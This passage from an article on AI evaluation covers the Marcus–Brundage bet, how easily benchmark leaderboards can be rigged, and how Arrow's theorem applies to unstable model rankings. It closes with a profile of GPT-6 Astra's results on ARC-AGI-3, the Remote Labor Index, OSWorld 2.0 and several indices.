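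The bet refers to "AI systems" in the plural, which seems to allow one system to write the screenplay and another to play the game. Metaculus requires one unified system, so several specialized systems could win the bet for Brundage without settling the Metaculus question.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the answer, and newer models have come out since. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to the video game task, but those games are much smaller than commercial ones, and the judges will have to decide what counts.

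### Why rankings are unstable

Many leaderboards rank models against each other instead of setting a pass mark. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to cheat on to put a given model first. They assumed that training on a test's questions raises the model's score on that test to 100% and leaves its other scores alone. They repeated the calculation for every model on two leaderboards. These are the median results:

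| Combining rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% of subjects | 54% of tasks |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

*Pairwise majority* puts a model first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the tests. The *win rate* is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a test, and the leaderboard averages this share over all the tests.

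Win rates are harder to rig than average scores because they limit how much a developer can gain from one test. If the best honest score on a test is 60%, a cheating model that scores 100% gains a 40-point lead, which can cancel out a 40-point deficit on another test when scores are averaged. Win rates count only the order of the scores, so the same score puts the model just one place ahead of the runner-up.

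The advantage is smaller for models close to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, with the arithmetic mean, about 1% of models could reach first place by cheating on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 0.5% with win rates. The assumptions also favour cheating, since training on leaked questions often raises a score by less than assumed and can worsen performance on other tasks.

Win rates have a different weakness. Zhang and Hardt (2024) illustrate it in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* with nine tests and three models, here called A, B and C. They then add a fourth model, D.

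| Number of tests | Order before | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Three models, A, B and C, take nine tests, and a model earns one win each time it beats another on a test. A and B tie with ten wins each, and C has seven. After a fourth model, D, joins, B has 19 wins, A has 16 and C has nine. B now leads A, although A, B and C rank in the same order as before on each test. B gained more wins because it beats D on all nine tests, whereas A beats D on only six.

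Majority voting does no better here. A beats B on six of the nine tests, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so each loses to one of the others and there is no overall winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems like these are unavoidable. With three or more models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

1. No single test dictates the overall ranking.
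2. If every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
3. The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two.
4. The rule produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of test results.

Win rates break the third condition and majority voting breaks the fourth.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to averages of scores, but Zhang and Hardt found a similar problem with averages. If you replace part of a test's answer key with random answers, the models' scores on that test move closer together but should stay in the same order, so the test has less influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of random answers that would change each leaderboard's ranking most.

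The more a benchmark's tests disagreed, the less stable its ranking of models was. SuperGLUE's tests mostly agree, with a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 (all tests rank the models in the same order) to 1 (the orders look random). Putting random answers in its answer keys could reverse the order of about 12% of its pairs of models. OpenLLM's six tests had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could be reversed. Across the benchmarks, diversity and instability had a correlation of 0.96. The 12% and 54% figures are worst cases, in which nearly all of a test's answer key could be random. When at least half of each answer key stayed intact, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs could still be reversed.

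For leaderboards based on win rates, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models instead of random answers. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, but on more than half of these leaderboards, at least one top model could move by half the list or more.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's fourth condition is too strong, because real results don't come in every possible combination. They studied measures such as accuracy and speed, each of which gives its own ranking. Majority voting gives a consistent overall ranking if the models can be lined up, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it. On MMLU, this pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures. But they could also find three measures that produced a circular ranking in 51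 of the 57 subjects. Evaluators therefore have to check case by case whether a consistent ranking is possible.

Triangulation requires varied tests, and Zhang and Hardt's results show that variety makes rankings of models less stable. A verdict about AGI is much less affected because it compares one system with a fixed standard. If a system must score 90% on every test, adding another model to the comparison cannot change whether the system passes.

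### A profile of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra has results on several very different tests. This profile describes the original model, not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often human evaluators consider the result at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In a table Anthropic published in November 2026, Astra met it on about 21%, and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 on 41.3%.

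Two more results concern work. EconoTimes reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI's announcement left out GDPval, but the testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Astra's rating on it was about 80 points lower than Sol's. On the usual scale for such ratings, evaluators would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 39% of the time.

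| Test | Astra's result | Definition of AGI it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% in the Standard harness, up to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter | ARC Prize's |
| Remote Labor Index | About 21% | OpenAI's |
| GDPval-AA | About 80 points below Sol | OpenAI's |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | OpenAI's, for work on a computer |
| Epoch AI's index | 169, first place | None directly |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 61, level with Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 on 66 | None directly |
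| The ten abilities | No published score | Hendrycks and colleagues' |

Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's index but not on Artificial Analysis's. Epoch's index combines more than 50 benchmarks, while Artificial Analysis's covers knowledge, programming and reading comprehension. Fable 5.1 led on almost all the programming tests, but Epoch had only one programming result for Astra at that point, from a run at medium reasoning effort, so Astra's weakness in programming had little effect on its Epoch score.

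Astra and Sol tied on Artificial Analysis's index despite having different strengths. On one test of factual knowledge, Astra's rate of invented answers was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, but Astra did worse than Sol at customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

Neither index has a score that corresponds to human ability, so ranking first on either shows only that a model is ahead of other models. Averaging the percentages in the table wouldn't help either. ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index would average 42% with one harness and 60% with the other, but these averages would be meaningless because one test counts moves in a game and the other counts acceptable projects.

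The results are more useful taken separately. Astra's score with the Provider Adapter is strong evidence that it can learn a new game as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize's definition requires this, along with much else. But if Astra matches professionals on only a fifth of freelance projects, it is hard to argue that it outperforms people at most valuable work. The score would have to be wrong by a wide margin to change that conclusion, even though freelance projects are a narrow sample of the economy and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. None of these tests measures whether Astra can remember next month what a user tells it today, so they cannot show whether it meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.
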